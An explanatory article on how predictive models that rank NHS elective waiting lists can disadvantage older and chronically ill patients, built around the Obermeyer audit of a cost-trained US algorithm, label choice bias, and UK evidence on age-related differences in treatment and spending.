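# Algorithmic ranking of elective waiting lists and bias by age and chronic illness

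## What is an elective waiting list, and how does an algorithm rank the people on it?

Elective care is non-emergency treatment that doctors can schedule ahead of time, such as a hip replacement or cataract operation. The term does not mean that the treatment is optional. An elective waiting list is the queue of people whom a clinician has referred for such treatment and who have not yet started it. Hospitals have traditionally ordered the list by how long patients have waited and by the judgement of consultants (senior specialist doctors). Some now use scores to help decide the order, and some of those scores come from predictive models, which are formulas that analysts fit to the records of past patients. The worry is that such a model can rank older people and people with chronic illness lower than their condition warrants.

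Waiting lists form when more people need treatment than hospitals can treat at once. In a health service that is free to the patient, the queue, rather than price, limits demand. The systematic review *Patient prioritisation methods to shorten waiting times for elective surgery* (Rathnayake, Clarke and Jayasinghe, 2021) describes waiting lists as a form of rationing without prices.

According to NHS England's *NHS referral to treatment (RTT) waiting times data* (2026), the English waiting list held 7.3 million pathways at the end of June 2026. A pathway is one referral for one condition, so a person waiting for both a hip and a cataract operation counts twice. About 6.2 million people were on the list, and the median wait was 11.9 weeks. Patients in England have a right to start treatment within 18 weeks, and the national standard is that at least 92% of those on the list should be within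 that limit. In June, 65.8% were, and 105,711 pathways had passed a year. The list had reached 7.37 million by the end of August after a second monthly rise, as Turner reported in *Frankie Swords warns as Nhs Waiting List England Data hits 7.37 million* (2026).

In June, hospitals opened about 1.97 million new pathways and completed about 1.66 million. The list grows by less than the difference because people also leave it in ways that the monthly returns miss. The Health Foundation, a think tank, points to rising referrals, mostly from GPs. *NHS likely to fall 'a long way short' of waiting times target* (Kirby, 2026) reported the foundation's projection that by 2029 hospitals will be treating 92% of patients within 35 weeks, about twice the target time.

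Maureen, an invented patient, is 79 and waiting for a hip replacement. She also has heart failure and diabetes, which doctors call comorbidities, meaning illnesses she has in addition to the one she is waiting to have treated. She is 40th on the list of a surgeon who replaces four hips a week. If the surgeon moves her up to 10th, she has her operation seven and a half weeks sooner, and the 30 people she has passed each wait a little under two days longer. Those delays also add up to seven and a half weeks. Re-ordering a list only changes who waits longer, because it adds no operations. The case for doing it, according to Rathnayake and colleagues, is that the people in greatest need get treated first.

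On the raw figures, older people in England do not wait longer than everyone else. NHS England's first breakdown of the list by age (2025) showed that people of working age were slightly more likely than under-18s or over-65s to have waited more than 18 weeks. The Strathspey Herald reported from the same release that 3.0% of working-age patients and 3.0% of those under 19 had waited over a year at the end of June 2025, compared with 2.5% of those over 65. One likely reason is that doctors often prioritise older patients, as The Health Foundation observed in *Equal waiting for elective care?* (2026). Another may be that older and younger patients tend to need different treatments. In June 2026, 73.8% of waits were under 18 weeks in ophthalmology, the largest specialty among over-65s, compared with 61.0% in gynaecology, the largest among adults under 65.

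NHS England warns in its *Waiting List Minimum Data Set (WLMDS) Information* that these age figures come from weekly hospital returns, which are checked less than the headline statistics. More importantly, the published breakdown doesn't show how ill the patients are or which operation they are waiting for. If older patients are sicker or deteriorate faster, a fair order would give them shorter waits, and 2.5% waiting over a year might still be too many.

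### Three ways to order a list

The simplest rule is to treat people in the order they joined the list, so Maureen's pain and heart failure make no difference to her place. National targets encourage this because they are based on weeks waited, not severity. A hospital required to have nobody waiting more than a year has a reason to bring forward whoever is closest to that limit.

Priority categories are bands of clinical urgency. In *Tackling health inequalities on NHS waiting lists*, Robertson, Blythe and Jefferies (2023) describe the codes that the NHS introduced for surgery in 2021, when the pandemic had increased the backlog. A patient coded P2 should wait less than a month and a patient coded P3 less than three months, while a P4 can safely wait longer. P1 is mostly for emergencies, and P6 is for people who have asked to postpone. Maureen would plausibly be a P4, as would most of the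 people around her on the hip list. The bands don't determine the order of patients within them, so the hospital uses time waited or the consultant's judgement. Robertson and colleagues found little published evidence of how consultants make that judgement. Some clinicians told them that a patient's repeated visits to accident and emergency (A&E), or caring duties that the patient cannot carry out while waiting, can influence the decision.

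An algorithm calculates a score for each patient, and the hospital sorts the list by score. Few patients have the same score, so sorting by score can put hundreds of P4 patients in order.

Some scores are fixed points systems, in which a group of experts chooses the factors and decides how many points each is worth. A Spanish score for obesity surgery, for example, adds up points for body mass index, related illnesses and the effect on work and social life. Other scores come from predictive models. Analysts choose an outcome, and a computer finds the weights that best predicted it in past patients. If the experts behind a points system take two points off Maureen because she is 79, she can read the rule and object to it. A predictive model can have the same effect without anyone intending it, and this may be discovered only when somebody checks the results by age.

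### From past records to a place in the queue

Suppose that Maureen's hospital decides to rank its hip list with a predictive model. (The figures in this example are invented.)

The analysts start with the records of 10,000 people who joined the list in earlier years. For each person, they want an outcome for the model to predict, called the label. Ideally the label would be the person's need, meaning how ill or impaired they are and how much care that calls for, regardless of the care they received. Hospital databases don't record need, but the accounts do record the cost of each person's care in the year after they joined the list. Sicker people generally cost more to treat, so the analysts use one-year cost as the label. Cost is then a proxy for need, meaning a measurable quantity used in its place.

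They then pick the inputs, which are facts about each patient at the time of joining, such as age, diagnoses and recent visits to A&E. In the simplest kind of model, the predicted cost for patient $i$ is a weighted sum of the inputs:

$$\hat{y}_i = b_0 + b_1 x_{i1} + b_2 x_{i2} + \dots$$

Fitting the model means finding the weights $b$ that bring the predictions as close as possible to the costs $y_i$ that the hospital actually recorded, usually by making the sum of the squared errors, $\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2$, as small as it can be. Say that the fit gives a starting figure of £1,500, plus £20 for each year of age over 50, £1,400 for heart failure, £700 for diabetes and £300 for each A&E visit in the past year. Maureen has been to A&E once. Her score is

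$$1{,}500 + (29 \times 20) + 1{,}400 + 700 + 300 = 4{,}480.$$

Real models may use hundreds of inputs and let them interact, but the principle is the same.

The £1,400 is the amount that heart failure added to past patients' bills. If some of those patients missed appointments because they could not travel, or surgeons declined to operate on the frailest (frailty is reduced physical reserve, common in old age, that makes recovery from illness or surgery harder), their bills would have been smaller than their illness warranted. The algorithm would then give Maureen's heart failure a smaller weight too.

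Next, the software sorts everyone by score, highest first. Maureen's score of £4,480 puts her 10th, but that place is only as accurate as the records used to calculate it. Hospitals often hold some data, such as A&E visits, in a separate system, according to a commentary in HSJ, a trade journal for health service managers. If Maureen's visit never reaches the model, her score falls to £4,180 and she moves down the list, though nothing about her has changed. The commentary raises two other problems. Hospitals will adjust the weights to suit themselves, so two hospitals could rank the same patient quite differently. Patients will also move up and down the list as their own and others' details change, which makes it hard to tell anyone how long they will wait.

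The clinician then decides how to use the ranking. Maureen's surgeon might follow it as it stands, use it only to pick out patients for review, or overrule it, for instance because her heart failure needs attention before she can have an anaesthetic. A score does little good or harm if clinicians disregard it. In one Spanish study that Rathnayake and colleagues reviewed, hospitals gave knee patients priority scores, yet the order of operations looked much like first come, first served.

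### What counts as bias

A hospital might prefer to rank people by capacity to benefit rather than by need. Capacity to benefit is how much treatment would improve a patient's health compared with no treatment. Maureen's need is great because she is in constant pain and can no longer manage her stairs. A new hip might give her back her independence, but heart failure makes the operation riskier and may leave her fewer years to enjoy the result. A healthy 55-year-old with a slightly better hip has less need and perhaps more to gain over 20 years. Maureen would rank ahead of this patient by need but might rank behind by long-run benefit. Both calculations could be correct, so we have to know what a ranking was supposed to measure before we can call it biased.

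If the ranking is meant to reflect need, a score is biased when patients with the same score have different need depending on their age or chronic illness. For example, if doctors examined everyone who scored about £4,480 and rated their need from 0 to 100, they might find that the under-65s averaged 50 and the over-75s averaged 65. An older patient would then have to be sicker than a younger one to get the same place in the queue.

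A model can have this fault and still predict its label very well. The usual test of a score is calibration, the property that people with the same score have the same average outcome, whichever group they belong to. Write $S$ for the score, $Y$ for the label, $N$ for need and $G$ for the age group. Calibration requires that

$$E[Y \mid S=s,\, G=\text{older}] = E[Y \mid S=s,\, G=\text{younger}],$$

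while bias against older people means that

$$E[N \mid S=s,\, G=\text{older}] > E[N \mid S=s,\, G=\text{younger}].$$

A model can be calibrated for cost even if older and younger patients with the same score differ in need. It is calibrated if, for example, patients in each age group with a predicted cost of £4,480 go on to cost £4,480 on average. This test cannot detect the gap in need because the data never included need. The result is label choice bias, which occurs when the label (here, cost) differs from the intended target (need) by more for some groups than for others.

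The definition does not in itself put older people at a disadvantage. If the analysts had chosen death within five years as the label, Maureen's age and heart failure would have given her a far higher score than a younger patient with an equally bad hip. Whether that helped her would depend on how the hospital used the score, because one surgeon might treat a high risk of death as a reason to operate sooner and another as a reason to doubt that the operation is worth doing.

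### How far AI has entered this work

The King's Fund, a health think tank, interviewed NHS staff between December 2022 and June 2023 and found one hospital trust, University Hospitals Coventry and Warwickshire, using AI to prioritise people on its waiting list. It also found that such efforts were local and at an early stage. Some hospitals use C2-Ai, a commercial tool that estimates a patient's risk of harm. Adoption may well have spread since 2023, though how far is unclear. On the liver list, by contrast, a formula largely determines the order. The UK's Transplant Benefit Score (TBS) ranks most adults waiting for a liver by the survival they would probably gain over five years.

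National investment has gone mainly to uses of AI other than ranking waiting lists. In July 2026, NHS England's *NHS accelerates artificial intelligence rollout to cut waiting times* set out plans to spend £10 billion on technology over three years. The main AI items are software that takes notes during appointments and a triage tool in the NHS App, the health service's app for patients. For planned care, the plans include digital tools to help staff manage patients but do not mention a model for ranking surgical lists.

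The triage tool asks a person about their symptoms, adapts its questions to the answers, and then either directs them to a service, such as a GP, a pharmacy or A&E, or passes the details to clinicians who decide how urgent the case is. NHS England expects it to reach more than 200,000 patients within a year and to be open to all users of the app by April 2028. Maureen might have used it when her hip first began to hurt and she was trying to see a GP. It does not help decide her place on the surgeon's list for the operation, though it is easy to confuse with an algorithm that does.

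## How did a model trained on cost underrate sick patients?

Maureen's invented hospital used next year's cost as its label. US hospitals and insurers use the same label, though to choose patients for extra care rather than to order a surgical list. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) compared one such algorithm's scores with patients' medical records. They found that Black patients had to be sicker than White patients to get the same score, and they traced the gap to the use of cost as the label. They could do this because they had the algorithm's inputs, scores and label, along with data on what later happened to the patients. Most earlier researchers had studied commercial algorithms from the outside, so they could show unequal results but only guess at the cause.

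### The programme and its score

A high-risk care management programme gives people with complex illnesses a team of dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments, in the hope of keeping them out of hospital. Places are expensive, so the hospital has to choose who gets one. Ideally it would choose the patients who would benefit most, but that means estimating how each person would fare with and without the programme. Health systems usually assume instead that the people with the greatest need will benefit most. Developers then assume that these people will also cost the most, and the audit tested this second assumption.

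The algorithm was Impact Pro, according to the Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019). Optum, a division of the insurer UnitedHealth Group, sells it to hospitals. It predicts a patient's total medical spending over the coming year from the previous year's insurance claims data, including age, sex, type of insurance, diagnoses, procedures, drugs and detailed costs. It does not use race. By industry estimates, tools of this kind score about 200 million people in the United States each year.

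The hospital in the audit applied two thresholds to the score. It automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the programme and referred those above the 55th to their primary care doctor, who saw some further information about them and decided whether they would benefit.

The main sample was 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients from 2013 to 2015. They were 51 years old on average and all had insurance, mostly commercial. Obermeyer and colleagues' main stand-in for need was the number of chronic conditions active in the year the score was meant to predict. The researchers also used blood tests and blood pressure readings.

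### Equal scores, unequal illness

At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8, a difference of 26%. Diagnosis counts leave out illnesses that no doctor has recorded, but clinical measurements also showed that Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same score. Their systolic blood pressure was 5.7 mmHg higher, and their HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar, was 0.6 percentage points higher. Using earlier research, Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that these two gaps imply differences in mortality of 7.6% and 30% respectively.

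The same score was badly calibrated for need, but it looked fair when checked against cost because Black and White patients with similar scores went on to cost similar amounts. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059.

Both results can hold because the health system spent less on Black patients who were equally ill. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 a year less. The gap was still $1,144 among patients with the same specific illnesses. Black patients had lower costs for inpatient surgery and specialist appointments, and higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. The difference in surgery matters most for waiting lists, because an operation that a patient needed but never had produces no bill and is recorded as no need when cost is the label.

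The audit does not establish why spending differed. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poorer patients, even with insurance, may struggle to find transport or get time away from work and children. They also point to Black patients' lower trust in the health system and to discrimination by doctors. The model would produce the same bias whichever was the main cause, because it learns only from the amount spent.

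### How could patients who cost more be scored too low?

The model underrated Black patients because they were much sicker than White patients but cost only a little more. Black patients in the sample had an average of 1.90 active chronic conditions against 1.20 for White patients, or 58% more. Their average cost was $8,442 a year against $7,540, or 12% more.

A simplified calculation shows how the figures fit together. Suppose that a White patient with $n$ conditions costs $a + kn$ dollars a year, and that a Black patient with the same conditions costs $d = 1{,}801$ dollars less. The difference in average cost between the groups is then

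$$k(1.90 - 1.20) - 1{,}801 = 8{,}442 - 7{,}540 = 902,$$

which makes $k$ about $3,860 per condition. The extra illness adds roughly $2,700 to the average Black patient's bill and the lower spending takes away $1,800, leaving about $900.

Now take a Black patient and a White patient whom the model expects to cost the same. Their numbers of conditions must differ by

$$n_{\text{Black}} - n_{\text{White}} = \frac{d}{k} = \frac{1{,}801}{3{,}860} \approx 0.47.$$

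The Black patient must have about half a condition more to get the same score. Real costs don't rise in a straight line, and the measured gap at the 97th percentile was one full condition. But the simplified example shows that the bias follows from predicting cost correctly, so a better cost model would not remove it.

Comparing the groups' average scores is a poor check for bias. Black patients' average score was at the 52nd percentile and White patients' at the 50th, so the averages alone might have suggested that the algorithm slightly favoured Black patients. The bias appears only in comparisons between people with the same score, or between people who are equally ill.

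### How many places were at stake?

Obermeyer and colleagues estimated the size of the effect by simulating a programme without the gap in health. They swapped a White patient just above the threshold with a Black patient just below it whenever the Black patient had more chronic conditions, and continued until the patients at the margin were equally ill. With the threshold at the 97th percentile, this raised the Black share of the automatically identified group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

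The 46.5% is probably best treated as an upper limit, because the simulation uses the conditions that patients turned out to have, which nobody knows when the score is calculated. It also swaps patients in one direction only, so a very sick White patient below the threshold stays there.

The team's experiment with labels gives a better idea of what a real model could do. They trained three new models on two-thirds of the patients and tested them on the remaining third. The models differed only in the label they were trained to predict, and none used race as an input. One predicted total cost, another predicted avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted the number of active chronic conditions. The table describes the 3% of patients whom each model scored highest.

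| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three models are reasonably good at finding patients who will be both expensive and ill. The patients ranked highest by the chronic-conditions model still account for 12.1% of all costs, four times their share of the population. But the proportion of Black patients in the top group nearly doubles, from 14.1% to 26.7%, when the model is trained to predict chronic conditions instead of total cost.

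Obermeyer and colleagues use this comparison as their test for label choice bias. If $R$ and $R'$ are the scores from models trained on two different labels, and $t$ is a threshold that picks out a group of similar size, there is no such bias between the labels when

$$P(\text{Black} \mid R > t) = P(\text{Black} \mid R' > t).$$

The test shows that two labels lead to different choices, but not which label is closer to need. The team relied on the medical records to judge that.

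Total cost was a plausible label, because one aim of the programme is to save money and the patients with the highest future costs might offer the largest savings. But the evidence on such programmes suggests that they work mainly by preventing crises that lead to emergency care, while spending on primary care and help at home goes up. If so, avoidable cost would have suited the programme's purpose better. A model trained on it would also have picked one and a half times as many Black patients as one trained on total cost.

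### Did doctors correct the score?

Doctors reviewed every patient who scored above the 55th percentile, so the score alone did not determine who joined the programme. The doctors could have undone much of the bias if they had recognised which patients were sicker than their scores suggested.

The programme enrolled about 1.3% of the sample, and 19.2% of those enrolled were Black. To see how much the doctors' decisions affected that share, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a programme that enrolled the same number of people from each score band but picked them at random within the band. Black patients made up 18.3% of the simulated group. When the simulation instead picked the people with the most predicted chronic conditions within each band, the share was 26.9%.

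Doctors moved the share by about one percentage point, when better use of the available records could have moved it by more than eight. Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that doctors corrected a small part of the bias, but they report a p-value of 0.83 for the difference between 19.2% and 18.3%, so chance could easily explain that difference. Enrolment also depended on more than the doctor's opinion. For instance, patients in nursing homes and people with gaps in their insurance were not eligible.

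These figures suggest that a clinician's review may not make a biased score safe. But they describe busy primary care doctors deciding whether to add someone to a programme. A surgeon who has examined Maureen's hip knows more about her need for the operation than a claims database can show, and might correct a bad score more often than those doctors did.

### How far does the audit reach?

Obermeyer and colleagues studied one academic hospital and compared patients by race. A cost label would also underrate older people if they too receive less care for the same illness. In the programme studied, a low score meant a missed offer of extra care, whereas on a surgical list it means a longer wait. The study also measured how sick patients were, which is not quite the same as how much they would have gained from the programme.

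Results from the algorithm's manufacturer have largely resolved the concern about relying on a single hospital. After finishing their analysis, the researchers contacted the company, which repeated it on its own national data from 3,695,943 commercially insured patients and found the same pattern. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients with the same scores.

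The two sides then tried a new label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, and left the rest of the model unchanged. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758 conditions.

Optum nevertheless objected to the conclusion. UnitedHealth Group told the Star Tribune that the researchers had shown the model to be "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do". Optum also called the conclusion "misleading", according to a news report in the AI Incident Database, because the cost model is only one of many things that hospitals should use to choose patients, the most important being the doctor's expertise. Its spokesman later said in an Undark article that the study "grossly mischaracterized" the tool on the basis of one health system's incorrect use of it.

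The company is right that the model predicted what it was trained to predict. Its argument about doctors' expertise is weaker, because doctors at this hospital changed very little. The hospital's use of the score does not look unusual either. Obermeyer and colleagues describe the algorithm's stated goal as predicting complex health needs, and note that the Society of Actuaries, a professional body, judged the ten most widely used tools by how well they predicted cost.

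### Tests on other data and other models

Researchers have since found lower spending on Black patients in much larger groups. In *Disparities in Health Care Spending and Utilization Among Black and White Medicaid Enrollees*, Wallace, Lollo and colleagues (2022) studied nearly two million people in three states. Annual spending was $413 lower for Black adults than for White adults after adjustment for age, sex, area and recorded illness. Medicaid, the public insurance scheme for people on low incomes, charges patients little or nothing, so the price of care should not explain much of the difference. The $413 gap is well below $1,801, but the two figures come from different populations and methods.

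Singh and Natesan Ramamurthy (2019), in *Understanding racial bias in health using the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey data*, looked for the pattern in a nationally representative US survey. They trained a model to predict who would be in the most expensive tenth of the population, and it put 10.7% of White people and 6.8% of Black people in that group. The Black people in the group averaged 2.58 nights in hospital the following year, and the White people 1.32. Unlike Optum's algorithm, this model had race as an input, so it could learn directly that Black people cost less.

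The main challenge comes from another company, Milliman. In *Testing Milliman Advanced Risk Adjuster models for racial bias*, Rode and Leida (2020) tested two cost-prediction models that their firm sells. They used data from Medicare, the public insurance scheme that mainly covers people over 65, on 135,247 Black patients and an equal number of White patients of similar ages. In the top 3% of scores from one model, Black patients had 21.5 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 21.7. With the other model, both groups averaged 22.1.

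So a cost label does not always produce the gap. Rode and Leida think their models avoid it because the models exclude past cost as an input and make little use of past procedures. A patient who received too little care last year does not get a lower score because that care cost little. This may well help, but it can't be the whole explanation, because Singh and Natesan Ramamurthy also left out past cost and still found a gap.

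The Medicare data may explain more of it. In the age-matched sample, Black patients had almost exactly as many recorded conditions as White patients and cost 7% more, at $978 a month against $915. Cost did not understate their illness on this measure, so there was little bias for the models to learn. The measure also favors the models, because Rode and Leida counted conditions recorded in insurance claims, and the models calculate their scores from conditions recorded in earlier claims. An illness that no doctor has diagnosed is missing from both. Rode and Leida acknowledge this, and they had no blood tests to check how severe each illness was.

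Other research on Medicare suggests that recorded diagnoses don't fully capture how sick people are. *Risk Adjustment And Promoting Health Equity In Population-Based Payment* (2023) reported that the programme's payment formula predicts between $376 and $1,264 a year more for Black and Hispanic people than Medicare spends on them. Their spending is lower than that of White people after adjustment for recorded illness, even though their health and ability to function are worse. A formula that predicted their costs more accurately would give them lower scores.

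In *Testing the Fairness-Accuracy Improvability of Algorithms*, Auerbach, Liang and colleagues (2024) re-examined the original hospital's algorithm to see whether a different model could choose sicker Black and White patients while narrowing the gap between the two groups. They trained models to predict chronic conditions and compared the top 3% of patients with the hospital's own top 3%. Averaged over seven random splits of the data, the number of conditions rose from 6.5 to 7.6 among the chosen Black patients and from 5.1 to 7.4 among the chosen White patients, so the model trained on cost had missed sicker patients of both races. When Auerbach and colleagues defined accuracy as the cost of the patients chosen, they could not show that any such improvement was possible.

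### What has changed since 2019?

New York's insurance and health regulators wrote to UnitedHealth Group on the day the audit appeared in print, telling it to show that the algorithm was not discriminatory or stop using it. Obermeyer and colleagues were by then working unpaid with the manufacturer to build better health measures into a future version. It is unclear whether the company released one. The team also offered free help to other developers, according to *Can We Improve Racial Equity When Targeting Care Management Programs?*, a summary by NIHCM, the foundation that funded the work.

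The wider industry seems to have changed only in part. A year after the audit, the news site STAT found similar problems in several algorithms at hospitals across the country, according to the Health Policy Institute of Ohio's *Study: Healthcare software algorithms inadvertently infuse racism into care* (2020). *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms* (Coots, Linn and colleagues, 2024) still describes predicting future medical expenses as a common way to choose patients for care management.

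Some newer work targets outcomes closer to the programmes' purpose. *Prediction of non emergent acute care utilization and cost among patients receiving Medicaid* describes a model that predicts non-emergency use of acute care as well as cost, and its developers compared its errors across racial and ethnic groups. At 48 UCLA Health clinics in California, researchers offered extra care to patients an AI model had identified as at risk. They judged the programme by preventable emergency visits and hospital admissions, and *Proactive Care Management of AI-Identified At-Risk Patients Decreases Preventable Admissions* (2024) reports that the admissions fell.

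## Does a cost label disadvantage older people and people with chronic illness?

A cost label appears to favour older people and people with chronic illness. They cost more to treat than others, so a hospital that puts patients with the highest predicted costs first should move them up the list.

Older and frail people cost more to treat on average. The Institute for Fiscal Studies found in *How does spending on NHS inpatient care change in the last years* (2019) that between 2003 and 2018, the NHS spent 5.5 times as much on inpatient care for the average person aged 80 to 84 as for the average person aged 50 to 54. Among people who lived at least another year, the ratio was still four to one. Costs rise even more steeply with frailty. Johnston, Wen and Joynt Maddox found in *Relationship of a claims-based frailty index to annualized Medicare costs* (2020) that moderately or severely frail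 Medicare patients cost an average of $44,586 a year, compared with $5,724 for robust patients.

But group averages can hide a bias, as they did in the Obermeyer audit. Older people could cost more on average and still rank too low if the health service spends less on them than on younger people who are equally ill.

### How can a group cost more and still rank too low?

Suppose doctors could measure need on a scale from 0 to 10, and a health service spends £1,000 a year per point of need on 50-year-olds but £700 per point on 82-year-olds. (These figures are invented.) A 50-year-old with a need of 5 costs £5,000, and an 82-year-old with a need of 6 costs £4,200. A model that ranks patients by cost and predicts both costs perfectly will put the 50-year-old first, although the 82-year-old has the greater need.

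Now suppose that the average need is 3 among the 50-year-olds and 6 among the 82-year-olds. The younger group costs £3,000 per person and the older group £4,200. As in the objection, the older group is more expensive, by 40%, but its members still lose places to younger people who are less ill.

More generally, write $r$ for the amount spent per point of need, so that cost is $rN$. Two patients with the same predicted cost have needs in the ratio

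$$\frac{N_{\text{older}}}{N_{\text{younger}}} = \frac{r_{\text{younger}}}{r_{\text{older}}} = \frac{1{,}000}{700} \approx 1.43.$$

An 82-year-old would have to have a need score of about 7.1, or 43% higher, to rank level with the 50-year-old whose need is 5. The older group's average cost is higher whenever its average need is more than 1.43 times the younger group's, and here it is twice as high. Older patients can therefore cost more on average and still rank below younger patients with the same need.

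The model can apply the lower rate to older people only if its inputs indicate who is older. In cost models they usually do, because age is a standard input. Optum's algorithm used age but not race. If a model applied a single rate to everyone, say £850 per point, it would predict £4,250 for the 50-year-old and £5,100 for the 82-year-old, which is the right order. Deleting age from a real model might not correct the order, since diagnoses and past bills carry much of the same information.

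The arithmetic is the same for chronic illness. If a health service spends £1,000 per point of need on people with heart disease and £400 on people with dementia, a cost label will rank the second group too low, even if both groups are the same age. Whether this happens in practice depends on whether real spending per point of need differs between conditions.

### Do older people get less treatment for the same need?

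Some of the best evidence comes from bowel cancer, because English records show both tumour stage and patient fitness. In *Association between age and surgical resection*, Rashid, Blake and colleagues (2026) studied about 80,000 people diagnosed with stage II or III disease between 2017 and 2022. Surgeons operated on around 90% of fit patients up to age 75. By age 90, the rate fell to 62% among fully active people and 49% among those who could manage only light work. Among people too unfit to work, it fell from around 80% at age 60 to 26% at age 90. These rates are adjusted for comorbidities, frailty, stage and other differences between patients.

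Pilleron, Birch and colleagues (2025), in *Age-related differences in staging, treatment and net survival in relation to frailty*, found much the same in colon cancer. Among people with stage I to III disease who were classed as fit from their hospital records, 58% of those aged 85 to 99 had major surgery, about 30 percentage points fewer than those aged 50 to 64. Some of the "fit" older patients may have been frail, because the measure misses frail people who had not been admitted to hospital in the previous two years.

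Some of these patients will have refused surgery, and for others the surgeon may rightly have judged the risk too high. But fitness probably doesn't explain everything. Rashid and colleagues also compared hospitals, and after adjustment the middle half operated on 61% to 75% of patients over 75. For younger patients the range was narrower, at 85% to 91%.

The reason for not operating doesn't affect a cost label, but it matters if the hospital wants to rank people by capacity to benefit. A frail 90-year-old may have less to gain from major surgery, in which case a lower cost would be less misleading.

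Joint replacement is closer to Maureen's case, and there the rate falls only late in life. Lenguerrand, Ben-Shlomo and colleagues (2023), in *Inequalities in provision of hip and knee replacement surgery for osteoarthritis*, counted about 1.5 million operations in England between 2007 and 2017. Hip replacements rose from 14 a year per 10,000 people in their 50s to 58 among people in their 70s, then fell to 38 among those aged 80 and over. Knee replacements fell from 73 to 42 between people in their 70s and those aged 80 and over. This differs from the pattern Age UK warned of in *Age should not close the door to surgery* (2012), in which planned surgery declines steadily with age while the need for it grows.

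Lenguerrand and colleagues had no information on need, so their figures can't show whether the over-80s received too few operations for their need. An earlier study by Judge and colleagues did estimate need. The BMJ editorial *Unequal access to health care in England* describes how they used a simplified scale from New Zealand to identify people who needed a new joint. They compared estimated need with the number of operations in each area. Relative to need, people aged 85 and over received 32% fewer hip replacements and 13% fewer knee replacements than people in their 50s. But people aged 60 to 84, a group that includes Maureen at 79, received more than people in their 50s.

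The study also suggests that little of the need for hip replacements shows up in spending records at any age. For every 1,000 people in England who needed a hip replacement, 44 had one, according to *Assessing demographic access to hip replacement surgery in the United Kingdom*, a systematic review that draws on Judge and colleagues' work.

These figures are also hard to apply to a waiting list because they describe the whole population, including people whom no doctor ever referred. Maureen's hospital would train its model only on people who had joined the list. An 88-year-old whose GP decided against a referral is not in those records, so the missing operation can't lower anyone's predicted cost. An operation that a surgeon declined after the patient had joined can lower it, as can other care that people on the list went without. Undertreatment before referral matters more for models trained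 on everyone a health system covers, such as those used in care management.

### Spending near the end of life

Another way to look for lower spending is to compare people who are equally close to death, since most of them are seriously ill whatever their age. Hazra, Rudisill and Gulliford (2017), in *Determinants of health care costs in the senior elderly*, linked GP and hospital records for 98,220 people in England aged 80 and over. They added up the costs of GP care, prescriptions and hospital treatment between 2010 and 2014, separating the last 12 months of life from all other time. The table gives their yearly cost estimates for people with four to six comorbidities.

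| Age | Last year of life | Other years |
|---|---|---|
| 80–84 | £11,200 | £3,084 |
| 85–89 | £10,576 | £3,273 |
| 90–94 | £9,456 | £3,385 |
| 95–99 | £8,798 | £3,371 |
| 100 and over | £7,783 | £2,799 |

In the last year of life, the cost falls with each older age group and is 30% lower for centenarians than for people in their early 80s. The gap in the invented example happens to be the same size, but here everyone compared was dying. Hazra and colleagues also had no patients under 80, so they could not compare an 82-year-old with a 50-year-old.

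Outside the last year of life, costs do not fall steadily with age. People in their late 90s cost slightly more than people in their early 80s with a similar number of illnesses. These figures are more relevant to a waiting list, because only 4% of the time that Hazra and colleagues observed at ages 80 to 84 was in the last year of life. People with the same number of illnesses are also not necessarily equally ill. Hazra and colleagues suggest that the healthiest people survive to the oldest ages, in which case some of the lower spending on centenarians may reflect milder disease.

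Evidence from other countries leans the same way but is inconsistent. *End-of-life expenditure on health care for the older population* (Kocot, Ferrero and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 61 studies from 22 countries. Twenty-two studies found only decreases in end-of-life spending with age, two found only increases, and 12 found mixed results that depended on factors such as the type of care or the cause of death.

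Among people aged 65 and over who died of cancer in England, hospital costs in the last year of life were 22% lower at 90 and over than at 65 to 69, according to *Intensity of care in cancer patients in the last year of life*. But patients with seven or more comorbidities cost 2.2 times as much as those with one to three. A cost label would therefore give patients with many comorbidities high scores, but these figures don't show whether the scores would be high enough.

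### Whose spending does the label count?

Hospitals and insurers generally have records only of the care they paid for. As people get older, more of their care comes from home helps, nursing homes and relatives, and much of this care never appears in a hospital's accounts.

*Healthcare use and costs in the last six months of life* shows how much a cost label can depend on which care it counts. People who died at 80 or older cost €49,901 on average in their last six months, compared with €42,053 for people who died younger. Home and community care made up 79% of the older group's total, and specialist and hospital care only 21%, or about €10,500. In the younger group, specialist and hospital care made up 57%, or about €24,000. The older group would therefore come first under a label that counted all care, but far behind under one that counted only specialist and hospital care.

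The share of cost that comes from home and community care is highest for dementia. Among people who died at 80 or older, this care accounted for 94% of the cost for those who died of mental and nervous diseases, mostly dementia, and 54% for those who died of cancer. Two patients who need the same amount of help could therefore have very different hospital records.

In the UK, the NHS pays for health care, while local councils pay for much of publicly funded social care, such as places in residential homes. Cummins, Julian and colleagues (2025), in *Public expenditure in the last year of life*, estimated that public bodies spent an average of £18,020 on health care and £7,440 on social care for each adult in the year before death. A label built from NHS costs would leave out the social care spending, as well as unpaid care by families, which Cummins and colleagues did not try to cost.

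### What happens to the label when a patient dies?

A one-year cost label excludes any costs the patient would have had after death. If a patient who costs £1,000 a month dies after three months, the label is £3,000 instead of £12,000. This could affect older people far more than younger ones. In Pilleron and colleagues' study, 56.7% of patients aged 85 to 99 died within a year of their colon cancer diagnosis, compared with 16.7% of those aged 50 to 64.

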